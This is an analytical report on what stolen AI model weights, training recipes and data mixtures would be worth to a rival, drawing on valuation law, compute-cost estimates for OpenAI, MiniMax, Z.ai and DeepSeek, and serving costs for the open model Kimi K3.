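# What leaked AI weights, training recipes and data mixtures are worth to a competitor

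## What are the three assets, and how can their value to a rival be measured?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time. People use these models to answer questions, write software and do office work. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the most capable ones and sell access to them, but publish little about how they build them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) lists what a developer may want to keep private, including the model's weights, architecture, training methods and training data. It also notes that OpenAI's GPT-4 report left out the kind of architectural details given in its GPT-3 paper, and that OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape" as a reason.

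A competitor might gain from three secrets in particular: the weights of the finished model, the recipe for training it, and the proportions of the different kinds of data in the training mix. Companies need to know roughly what each is worth to decide how hard to guard it. Governments negotiating AI treaties need to know too, because inspectors might have to see some of this material.

### How developers make a model

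Building a model starts with a corpus, the training data itself, collected and filtered. Software splits the text into tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the token that actually comes next slightly more probable. This process repeats across trillions of tokens.

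The result can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Later stages, called post-training, turn it into a useful one. Developers typically train the model on examples of good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They also have it attempt problems whose solutions a program can check, and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

Most developers keep these details private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes them. With *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), it released the data, code and intermediate versions of a family of models. It pretrained the largest, which has 32 billion parameters (another word for weights), on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Two short stages followed, first on selected mathematics, code and question-answering material and then on long documents, before post-training.

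The final training run produces the released model, but much of the work comes before it. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the large model. Even in post-training, the team compared four learning rates. Experiment compute is the computing power used for such trials, for generating data and for training models that are never released. It can take up a large part of a developer's budget.

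After training, the developer serves the model by loading its weights onto chips in a data centre and selling the answers. It often does this through an API, which lets customers' own programs send requests and receive replies. Customers have no access to the weights.

### Weights, recipe and mixture

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A few of them, in an invented file, might look like this:

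```
layer 12, attention, query matrix, first row:
0.0131  -0.0427  0.0088  -0.0019  0.0256  -0.0304 ...
```

People can learn little from reading such a row, but anyone with the whole file and the right software and chips can run the model. The file is large. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, lists a total of 2.8 trillion parameters in the model card for *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model, which means the developer has published its weights for download. The weights are in a 4-bit format, so at half a byte each they take up about 1.4 terabytes. They would take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each, a common precision for training.

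The training recipe is the full set of choices by which a developer trains a model: the architecture, the order of the stages, the algorithms, the code and the hyperparameters. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, whereas training itself finds the weights. An invented fragment:

```
layers:                64
peak learning rate:    0.0004
warm-up:               2,000 steps
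batch size:            6 million tokens
final learning rate:   10% of peak
```

The learning rate sets how far each correction moves the weights, and the batch size is the amount of text the model processes between corrections. Warm-up is the number of corrections over which the learning rate climbs to its peak. Good values are hard to guess. Ettinger and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0003 for their 7-billion-parameter model and 0.0006 for the 32-billion one. They call the higher rate for the larger model unintuitive, though a batch twice the size partly compensates for it. An outsider reasoning from the small model might well have lowered the rate instead of raising it.

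A setting like that takes up a few characters. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (2026), a paper on how to choose data proportions, lists the main pretraining settings for three small models in a nine-row table. A complete recipe is much longer. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues observe that some know-how can be passed on in a few sentences of conversation, while a custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. The same recipe may also exist in code, internal documents and engineers' memories.

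The data mixture is the list of data sources and the share of training that each receives. Here is an invented one:

| Source | Share of training tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 61% |
| Computer code | 18% |
| Scientific papers | 11% |
| Books | 6% |
| Mathematics | 4% |

Real mixtures can have many more rows, and a developer may use a different one at each stage, but they still fit on about a page. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* starts with an equal mixture of five sources, which can be written in one line.

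The data mixture is a table of shares, separate from the corpus, which is the text itself. For pretraining, the Olmo team gathered a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and drew from it a training set of about 6 trillion, repeating some of the better material. At roughly four characters a token, that set is about 24 terabytes of text. (The team calls the selected tokens themselves a "data mix", so usage varies.) A thief who copied only the table of shares would still have to find the text, clean it and remove the duplicates.

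A mixture could also count as part of a recipe, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include methods of curating data among the "algorithmic insights" they want to protect. This report separates the two because one can leak without the other. The weights can also be public while the rest stays hidden. Anyone can download Kimi K3, but *Kimi-K3*, the model description on NVIDIA's site, lists the size of the text training data as undisclosed and notes that the developer's model card does not name the pretraining datasets.

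### Putting a price on a leak

Lawyers have long valued stolen know-how in several ways. According to Ghiam and Fuccile's *Understanding IP Damages, Part 4*, a thief's enrichment may be calculated from its profits, its increased productivity, the market share it gained or the development costs it saved. For AI, the useful measures are replacement cost, time saved and extra profit.

Replacement cost is what a rival would have to spend to obtain an equivalent asset without the leak, not what the owner originally spent. *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases* (Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) describes a suit in which the software company Epic Systems accused Tata Consultancy Services of taking thousands of its files. Tata's expert argued for cutting the estimate of avoided research costs by 30 to 40 percent, because labour costs less where Tata is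 based. The appeals court also treated the proper measure as the cost of the research Tata avoided, rather than what Epic had spent.

In AI, the gap between the two numbers also grows over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that pace, and with constant chip prices, a result that cost $80 million in computing would cost $40 million eight months later and $10 million after two years.

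Time saved is how much sooner a rival has a working equivalent because of the leak than it would have had one anyway. American courts call this a "head start". The value of that time varies. Half a year may decide who wins a large customer, but it may be worth nothing to a firm with no product to sell.

Extra profit takes in both of the other measures. Crouzet and Ma (2023), in *Financing and Valuation of Intangible Assets*, compare the ways in which appraisers estimate the income from assets without physical substance. They prefer the with-and-without method wherever an appraiser can apply it: estimate the value of the business if it uses the asset, estimate the value if it does not, and subtract. The difficulty lies in the second estimate, because a company that fails to obtain a rival's secret does not sit idle. It does the next best thing. Hence the rule:

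*Value to the rival = expected profit with the asset − expected profit with the best lawful substitute.*

"Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability, including a lawsuit or the asset turning out to be useless. The substitute might be an open-weight model, paid access to someone else's model, or, where law and contract allow it, distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It might also be the rival's own research as a fast follower, a developer that matches a leader's result soon after release, whether or not it copies. IVAS's *Valuation of Intangible Assets*, the professional guidance for valuers in Singapore, likewise tells them to assess the "availability of realistic alternatives".

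If a rival can lawfully rebuild the asset, the leak is worth no more to it than the replacement cost plus the profit it would forgo while rebuilding. The leak can easily be worth much less.

Suppose a developer spent $400 million on a model and a competitor obtains the weights. The competitor expects to earn $60 million by running the model for customers before newer ones displace it, but it would earn $55 million with a free open-weight model that is almost as good. The stolen weights are therefore worth $5 million to the competitor, a little over 1 percent of what they cost to make. If using them also carried an expected $8 million in penalties and lost customers, the competitor would do better not to use them.

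If there were no free model and an equivalent would cost the competitor $250 million to build, it would not build one to earn $60 million. If it had no other option, its best lawful course would be to stay out of the market and earn nothing. Ignoring penalties, the weights would then be worth the full $60 million. The developer's $400 million does not affect either calculation.

Free near-equivalents exist for some purposes. Moonshot's model card compares its open model, Kimi K3, with two closed models of July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line, Kimi K3 scored 88.3 against 88.0 and 88.8. On CritPt, which poses research-level physics problems, it scored 23.4 against 28.6 and 32.3. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents another family of open models, reports a similar pattern. Its 375-billion-parameter model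 beats a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra on a test of tool use, but expert scientific reasoning remains its main gap. So the closed weights of that summer would have been worth less to a seller of coding help than to a firm that needed physics. A thief would presumably target a newer model, perhaps an unreleased one, and free substitutes are likely to be further behind it.

Crouzet and Ma describe how other valuation methods err. One estimates the royalty a company would pay to license the asset, which tends to undervalue it because a licensee with some bargaining power keeps part of the benefit. Another takes the buyer's whole profit, subtracts a charge for its other assets and attributes the rest to the intangible asset, which tends to overvalue it. For example, a cloud company with loyal customers would make money from any decent model, so the profit due to those customers shouldn't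 be counted in the value of stolen weights.

### The owner's loss is a separate number

The federal trade secret statute, the U.S. Code's *§ 1836. Civil proceedings*, distinguishes what the owner lost from what the thief gained. A court may award the owner's actual loss plus any unjust enrichment not already counted in that loss, or a reasonable royalty instead of both. The loss and the gain can differ greatly. When the software company TriZetto sued its former subcontractor Syntel, TriZetto's expert estimated that Syntel had avoided about $285 million in research costs and that TriZetto had lost about $8.5 million in profits. The jury awarded the larger sum. Smolowe and colleagues recount that the appeals court reversed the award, reasoning that the secrets had kept their commercial value for TriZetto.

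Under the substitute rule, even the $285 million may overstate what Syntel gained, because Syntel might have dropped the work rather than pay for all that research.

A rival's gain from a leak differs from the owner's loss because, as Crouzet and Ma note, several parties can use the same intangible asset at once. An owner whose weights leak keeps the weights and loses only exclusive use of them. If the thief sells to customers whom the owner never served, the owner may lose almost nothing. The owner can also lose more than the rival gains. A rival that makes $5 million by undercutting the owner could force a general price cut that costs the owner $50 million. If the leak reaches every competitor, none gains an edge over the others, even if the owner loses heavily.

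### Complements and shelf life

None of the three assets earns anything without complements, the other resources that make it productive. Weights need chips and serving software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a recipe has value only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. A thief who lacks these might still sell the recipe to someone better equipped. A mixture needs a corpus to apply it to, plus most of what a recipe needs.

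The same leak is therefore worth different amounts to different recipients, and the values of several leaked assets cannot simply be added together. A recipe and a corpus may be worth far more together than apart, while a mixture adds little for a rival that already has the finished weights and only wants to run them.

Shelf life is how long a secret stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat these as two dimensions of the same property, and they expect some innovations to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. If a stolen asset brings in $5 million a month more than the best substitute, it is worth $30 million over six months, but only $10 million if an equal model is released for free after two. Time spent preparing to use the asset also comes out of its shelf life. A rival can start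 serving stolen weights as soon as it has set up the chips, but a stolen recipe brings in nothing until a training run has finished.

A secret can lose its commercial value while it is still a secret. A series of articles on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, explains that damages for theft may cover a period that ends before the secrecy does, if the thief's unfair advantage runs out first. Patents, which are public, can lose their value too. Crouzet and Ma give the example of a patented process for separating cotton fibre from seeds, which became very useful in the 1910s, when munitions manufacturers were buying gun cotton. Demand collapsed after the First World War ended in 1918, leaving the patent worthless, and its owner applied for a tax deduction for obsolescence.

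## Where does the money go when a model is built?

The computing bill for a new model covers the final training run and the experiments that precede it. A rival with stolen weights can skip both, but a rival with a stolen recipe can skip only the experiments and must still pay for its own final run. If final runs took most of the money, a leaked recipe would save little.

### Final runs and everything before them

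Developers seldom publish how much of their research and development computing budget goes to final training runs. In January 2026 the Chinese AI companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their listing documents disclosed their total spending on computing for research and development. Both companies publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate what the final training runs cost. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the two amounts. It also uses an earlier estimate for OpenAI by Epoch AI, the research group that published the study.

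For total spending, they used the twelve months to September 2025 for MiniMax and the twelve months to June 2025 for Z.ai. They then counted the final runs of models released in a window starting three months later, because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it. Their "final run" includes post-training. To turn the size of a run into dollars, they used this formula:

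*Cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour*

Operations are the individual sums a training run requires. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For most models, Denain and Wu assume Nvidia's H800 chip, which has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. They put utilisation in pretraining at 15 to 35 percent and the chip's price at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

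At 25 percent utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour, so a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations needs about 3.4 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $6.7 million. The same run costs $3.6 million at 35 percent utilisation and the lowest price, and $17 million at 15 percent utilisation and the highest price. To account for this uncertainty, Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from around these ranges. Each time, they applied the same price and utilisation to every model, so that errors would not cancel out across models.

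They found that final runs took a minority of the spending at all three companies:

| Company | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, year to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, year to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu describe the error bars on all three as wide. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, the video generator Hailuo 02. Their median estimate for the cost of training it is $18 million, about 40 percent of the company's spending on final runs, with a 90 percent range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, with a range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. That is probably too low, because the total still includes the cost of Hailuo's experiments.

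Z.ai's total covers rented computing but not the hardware it owns, so final runs may account for a smaller share of its spending than estimated. For reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses checkable problems, the study gives a utilisation range of 5 to 20 percent in its main text but 1 to 10 percent in its appendix. Using the lower range raises the estimated cost of post-training, and therefore of final runs. The shares measure spending rather than computing operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers are debugging, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

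The OpenAI estimate is the most useful for judging what a leading developer's secrets are worth, but it relies on second-hand documents. In September 2024, journalists saw figures that OpenAI had shared with investors, including projections for the last quarter of the year. The figures listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research computing, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research computing in 2024 and a total of $5 billion including training. If the research cost was spread over three years, the total would be $6 billion.

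OpenAI's largest final run was probably the one for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates that it used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 an hour would cost about $350 million. The lowest values give a total of $130 million and the highest give $1.2 billion, though all three are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Even $1.2 billion would be less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

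Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the leaders can spend less on experiments. Such companies can learn what works from papers, rumours and the leaders' products, so they should be able to devote a larger share of their computing to final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but it may have had extra help, since Anthropic has accused it of large-scale distillation. Z.ai does not clearly fit, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes more firmly that the spread of ideas has not removed the cost of experimenting, because MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. A leaked recipe could therefore save a follower money.

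### Staff and data

Computing is only part of the cost. Epoch AI has also broken down the operating expenses of three companies, in millions of dollars:

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing to serve customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (including other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | see above | 86 | 48 |
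| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

The Anthropic column comes from press reports of the company's own projections, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. The MiniMax and Z.ai columns come from the companies' listing documents. MiniMax spent about a third as much on staff as on research computing, and Z.ai spent about two-fifths as much. Some of those employees presumably work in sales or administration, so the research staff alone would cost less.

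The table has no line for data. If payments for licensed or labelled data fall under "other", they came to at most $86 million at MiniMax and $48 million at Z.ai, and that line must also cover costs such as rent and advertising. But a corpus costs more than the developer pays outside suppliers, because engineers spend time collecting and filtering text, and developers use chips to generate synthetic data (training material written by a model). The lines for staff and computing already include those costs. Company accounts therefore can't show what a rival with a stolen data mixture would have to pay to build the corpus.

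Epoch's two accounts also differ on MiniMax's spending. The table gives $142 million for research computing over nine months, while Denain and Wu give $141 million for a year that includes the same nine months. If the table is right, the full year's spending was probably higher and the share spent on final runs lower than 22.6 percent.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known training cost is much smaller than any of these totals. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending about $5.6 million to train its V3 model. The figure made headlines in January 2025, and many people mistook it for the whole cost of the model.

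DeepSeek multiplied chip-hours by a rental price of $2 an hour. As Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* quotes the company, each trillion tokens of pretraining took 180,000 hours on H800 chips. V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives the first line below:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
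| Later stages | 124,000 | $0.25 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general training-cost formulas to estimate that a model of V3's size would take about 2.5 million chip-hours. Its dollar estimate is only $2.9 million because it assumes cheaper computing. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips could complete the pretraining in just under two months.

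The $5.6 million leaves out almost every other cost. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, lists research, testing new designs, gathering and cleaning data, salaries and owning the hardware. For example, V3 relies on multi-head latent attention, a technique DeepSeek introduced in V2 in May 2024, which cuts the memory a model needs to keep track of a conversation by about 93 percent. According to Patel and colleagues, developing it took a team several months and required chip time for trials. The sum also excludes the cost of R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3 to match OpenAI's o1.

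Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips over its history. They put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at a further $944 million. They estimate that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100 and H800. All of these figures are outsiders' estimates, not company accounts.

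Comparing $5.6 million with $1.6 billion exaggerates the gap, because the first is a rental charge for one run and the second is the purchase price of equipment that lasts for years. DeepSeek also shares the chips with High-Flyer, which uses some of them for trading. Chip-hours are a better comparison. A fleet of 50,000 chips can supply 438 million of them a year, and training V3 used about 0.6 percent of that. The rest went to experiments, other models, customers, trading and idle time, but DeepSeek has not disclosed the proportions.

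A rival that already has V3's recipe, code and corpus and can rent the chips could probably train the model again for about $5.6 million. A rival starting from nothing would have to spend much more.

### What a thief would avoid paying

OpenAI's 2024 figures give a rough idea of the sums at stake at a leading developer. It spent $5 billion on research computing, of which about $0.5 billion went on final training runs and $4.5 billion on everything else. Suppose a competitor wants equivalents of all the models OpenAI built with that money and, without a leak, would have to repeat all the work.

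A competitor that steals the weights avoids the whole $5 billion, because it needs neither the experiments nor the final runs. It would still have to pay for its own experiments to build a successor. If it already had an equally good recipe, stealing the weights would save it only the $0.5 billion for the final runs.

If the competitor steals the recipe instead, it avoids up to $4.5 billion in spending but must still pay $0.5 billion for final runs. The real saving would be smaller, because part of the $4.5 billion paid for synthetic data, which the competitor would still have to generate even though the recipe may explain how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a leak could erase advantages that took years and billions of dollars to establish.

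A competitor that steals the data mixture saves only the cost of the experiments that OpenAI ran to choose the proportions. OpenAI has not published that cost. If it were 5 percent of the $4.5 billion, a share chosen for illustration, the competitor would save $225 million. It would still have to pay for the other experiments, the corpus and the final runs.

The savings overlap, so a competitor that stole both the weights and the recipe would save at most $5 billion on these models, not $9.5 billion. The recipe would also help it build later models.

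These sums are the most a thief could save on computing, because no sensible competitor would repeat everything OpenAI did. Many experiments fail, and a competitor that can see which approach succeeded doesn't need to try all the others. The $5 billion also paid for products that a company wanting only a chatbot would not rebuild, such as the video generator Sora Turbo. Some of the experiments serve later models too, which is presumably why OpenAI's accounts spread research computing over several years.

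The spending of actual followers suggests how far to reduce the estimate. For every dollar MiniMax spent on final runs, it spent about $3.40 on other research computing, compared with about $9.40 at OpenAI. At MiniMax's ratio, a follower making $0.5 billion of final runs would spend $1.7 billion on experiments and other preparatory work:

| What leaks | Avoided if the rival would repeat everything | Avoided at MiniMax's ratio |
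|---|---|---|
| Weights | $5,000 million | $2,200 million |
| Recipe | $4,500 million | $1,700 million |
| Mixture, at an assumed 5% of the other computing | $225 million | $85 million |

The second column is only a rough guide. The recipe would save about $3.6 billion at Z.ai's ratio, or at MiniMax's ratio with the Hailuo models excluded. Both companies train far smaller models than OpenAI, and the cost of experiments may not grow in proportion to the cost of final runs. Some of their experiments also serve their own later models, so these ratios may overstate what it takes to copy a given model.

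The savings shrink further if a rival waits. At the eight-month halving time that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, OpenAI's $0.5 billion of final runs would cost a rival about $60 million two years later.

On the other hand, the calculation counts only computing. A rival that did the work itself would also have to pay researchers and acquire data. Anthropic's non-computing costs were $2.9 billion in 2025, compared with $4.1 billion for research computing, though only some of the $2.9 billion would have gone toward developing models.

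Developers now spend far more than OpenAI did in 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. It also reports that about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to research and training. That implies spending of around $8 billion. If final training runs still took a tenth of that, the rest would have come to more than $7 billion, but the proportion may have changed.

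Anthropic's spending has grown even faster. The company spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts third-quarter spending at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals don't separate research from the cost of serving customers, so they can't show how much a competitor would save by stealing Anthropic's training recipe.

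## What could a competitor do with stolen weights?

A competitor with stolen weights first has to get the model running. It could then let its own staff use the model, sell access to it, train it further into a product, use it to write training data, or use it to speed up AI research.

### Getting the file to run

A weight file is a long list of tensors, or grids of numbers, usually with a name for each. A forum discussion, *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, considers a thief who has only this file. The names, sizes and order of the tensors show much of the architecture. For example, Hyperstack, a company that rents out chips, describes Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K3 as having 896 "experts", blocks of the network of which only 16 work on any given token. Anyone with the file could count the experts, but the number 16 is a software setting that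 doesn't affect the tensors' sizes. The activation function, a simple formula that a layer applies to its results, doesn't affect them either. One participant in the discussion suggests trying the common functions in turn and keeping whichever works best.

How hard it is to work out the architecture from the weights depends on how unusual the design is. Another participant guesses that it could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, most of it spent reinventing unknown algorithms. Outsiders needed a fair amount of work to run Google's open model Gemma properly, even though they had a paper and a faulty implementation to start from. But a thief who can reach the weights can probably also copy some of the code, which would make the architecture much easier to work out.

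Running a model cheaply is harder than just getting it to run. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of the free serving program vLLM, gives a command of about ten lines that starts K3 on eight Nvidia B300 chips. Five days before the release, vLLM (2026) reported that its developers were finishing the software for this with Moonshot, Nvidia and AMD, while selected partners tested it. Someone who stole a closed model with a new design would have to do this work without help from the model's makers.

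Much of the work concerns caching. An agent carries out a task over many steps and sends its whole history back to the model at each one. SemiAnalysis' *A Brief Overview of Agentic Workloads* explains that the server can avoid reprocessing nearly all of that text if it has saved its earlier calculations. If an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, a server that rereads everything processes 2.55 million tokens, while one that saves its calculations processes 100,000. With many customers, the software must also send each conversation to the machine that holds its saved calculations, or move those calculations between machines, which is why SemiAnalysis calls serving agents a systems problem.

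The chips matter as much as the software. K3's file takes up 1.56 terabytes. Eight B200 chips have 1,536 gigabytes of memory between them, just too little to hold it, while eight B300s have 2,304, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero* by Umans, a company that hosts the model. Older chips can also run K3, but they may be very inefficient. Hyperstack ran it on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, a discounted rate for capacity that the provider can take back. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per dollar* puts the cost at $4.85 per million tokens on Nvidia's H200, against $0.05 to $0.22 on its newer GB300 system. The H200 setup also handled only about one session at a time, so the weights alone would be worth far less to a thief who could get only older chips.

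### What serving costs

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives the speed needed for a worked example. On coding-agent tasks, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second, one B300 processed 6,083 tokens a second. The cost follows from the chip's hourly price:

*Cost per million tokens = price per chip-hour ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000*

At 6,083 tokens a second, a chip processes about 21.9 million tokens an hour. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs $2.26 an hour at the rates of a hyperscaler (a company with its own large data centres) and $3.00 at retail. Advertised prices are higher. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives November medians of $5.02 for reserved chips and $9.32 for chips on demand.

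| Price of a B300 | Per chip-hour | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | $2.26 | $0.10 |
| Retail, SemiAnalysis estimate | $3.00 | $0.14 |
| Reserved, November median | $5.02 | $0.23 |
| On demand, November median | $9.32 | $0.43 |

A competitor that rents at the advertised median therefore pays two to four times as much as a hyperscaler to run the same weights. It might find a lower price, since advertised prices vary widely. For the H200, Sarı found on-demand offers from $2.09 to $13.78 an hour.

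These costs assume the chips are always busy. If customers keep them busy only half the time, the cost per token doubles. The token counts also include input, and most of an agent's input is text it has sent before, so a job that mainly writes new text would cost more per token. Faster service also costs more. When each user received 200 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis measured only 2,027 tokens a second per chip, which triples the cost per token.

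The chips may also be hard to find. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that almost none were available early in the year. In early November, Sarı could confirm availability for only 10 percent of B300 listings, though some of the others may have had stock.

### Selling access

Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, argues that a thief would not profit from selling access to a stolen model. His example is Russia, which has too few chips and too small an operation to match OpenAI's prices. He allows one exception, a stolen, unreleased model that offers better value than anything on the market. Even then, he expects the owner to release its best model and use its scale to outcompete the thief, though he wonders in a footnote whether bureaucracy would slow the company down.

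The serving costs support the first part of his argument. Umans charges $15 per million tokens of K3's output and $0.30 per million tokens of cached input. If 96 percent of an agent's tokens are cached input, 3 percent are new input and 1 percent are output, a million tokens bring in $0.44 before any charge for new input, with $0.29 from cached input and $0.15 from output. A seller that rents chips on demand spends $0.43 of that on chips, while a hyperscaler spends $0.10. If the hyperscaler halved its prices, it would still bring in about twice what it spends on chips, but the other seller would lose money if it matched them.

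A leading developer has at least a hyperscaler's cost advantage, which a thief renting a few servers could not match. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion.

But a thief has to beat the owner's price, which can be well above the cost of serving. Developers of closed models also want to recover what they spent on research, which a thief didn't have to spend. This can leave a lot of room to undercut them. Anysphere, for example, built Composer 2.5, a model for its coding tool Cursor, on free weights. It charges $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, which The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* describes as a fraction of what Anthropic and OpenAI charge.

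Banerjee is right that the owner would win a price war, but it might not want to start one over a small thief. If the owner sells $1 billion of access a year and the thief takes $20 million of that, halving prices to drive the thief out would cost about $500 million unless lower prices brought in many more sales, and a lawsuit would be cheaper.

Competition from free models limits the thief's profit more reliably. In October 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, an improved version of K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the command-line test, compared with 58.2 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model also passed GPT-6 Astra on a broader index by the testing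 firm Artificial Analysis. Customers looking for cheap coding help could buy this model from many hosts, so they would have little reason to buy Opus 5.5 from a thief.

A thief could also sell the weights. Banerjee suggests a government might pay more than $100 million for them, but he doubts they would be worth the money if open models are only a couple of months behind.

### Running the model in-house

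A competitor could have its own programmers and analysts use the stolen model privately. It would then avoid the price war and wouldn't need to find customers, and outsiders might never learn that it was using the model. It would still need chips and a few engineers to keep them running.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a reason why even this might be worth less than it seems. A developer can improve a model's answers by training it more or by letting it compute for longer on each question (inference scaling). As a rule of thumb, Ord suggests that ten times as much computing per question helps about as much as multiplying the pretraining by 10^0.7, or about five. A hundredfold increase per question would then help about as much as 25 times the pretraining. A thief gets whatever the owner achieved through training, but has to pay for the extra computing on every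 question.

Ord considers a case in which training stays at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, while the computing used to run the model on each task grows a hundredfold. A competitor that stole the weights would avoid only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which Ord says has been falling about fourfold a year. If people used the stolen model on anything like the scale of leading models, running it would cost far more than it had cost to train. With a fixed number of chips, the competitor could also handle only a hundredth as many tasks as it could without the increase in computing per task.

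The K3 figures suggest that Ord's argument applies to a competitor with millions of customers, but much less to one that wants the model for a few hundred engineers. One server with eight B300s can process 4.2 billion tokens a day and costs about $350,000 a year at the reserved price. If a software agent uses 50 million tokens a day, mostly cached, the server can support 84 agents for about $4,200 each a year. A final training run like GPT-4.5's might cost $350 million, and a competitor would have to rent about 8,000 chips for a year to spend that much on serving.

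Heavy thinking changes this only for some tasks. At the reserved price, a task that takes 100,000 tokens costs about 2 cents, and one that takes 10 million costs $2.30. A company would pay $2.30 to fix a software fault that would take an engineer an afternoon, but not to answer a routine customer question.

A thief that avoids a $350 million training run also saves that money however much it then spends on serving the model. A lawful alternative would need chips too. If it costs as much to run as the stolen model, the serving costs cancel out, and the stolen model is worth the extra revenue from its better answers. Ord's argument is strongest when the competitor is short of chips, or when high running costs leave few uses worth paying for.

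Developers have also kept putting more into the weights. Moonshot's K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion. Moonshot then made K3.1 Pro by giving K3 much more post-training, which raised its score on the company's own test of long coding tasks from 55.95 to 61.2 percent. According to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), the file is the same size and runs on the same eight chips. Anyone who steals the newer file gets the improvement without needing a larger server.

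Ord foresaw this possibility. He treats the use of more computing during training as a separate scenario, in which a developer has a model work slowly through hard problems and then trains a new model on the results. The new model can do some of this work quickly. In that scenario, more of the owner's spending ends up in the weights, so they are more valuable to steal.

### Building a product on someone else's weights

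A competitor could also train the stolen model further for a particular job. Companies already do this lawfully with open weights, and their experience is the closest public evidence of what a thief might gain.

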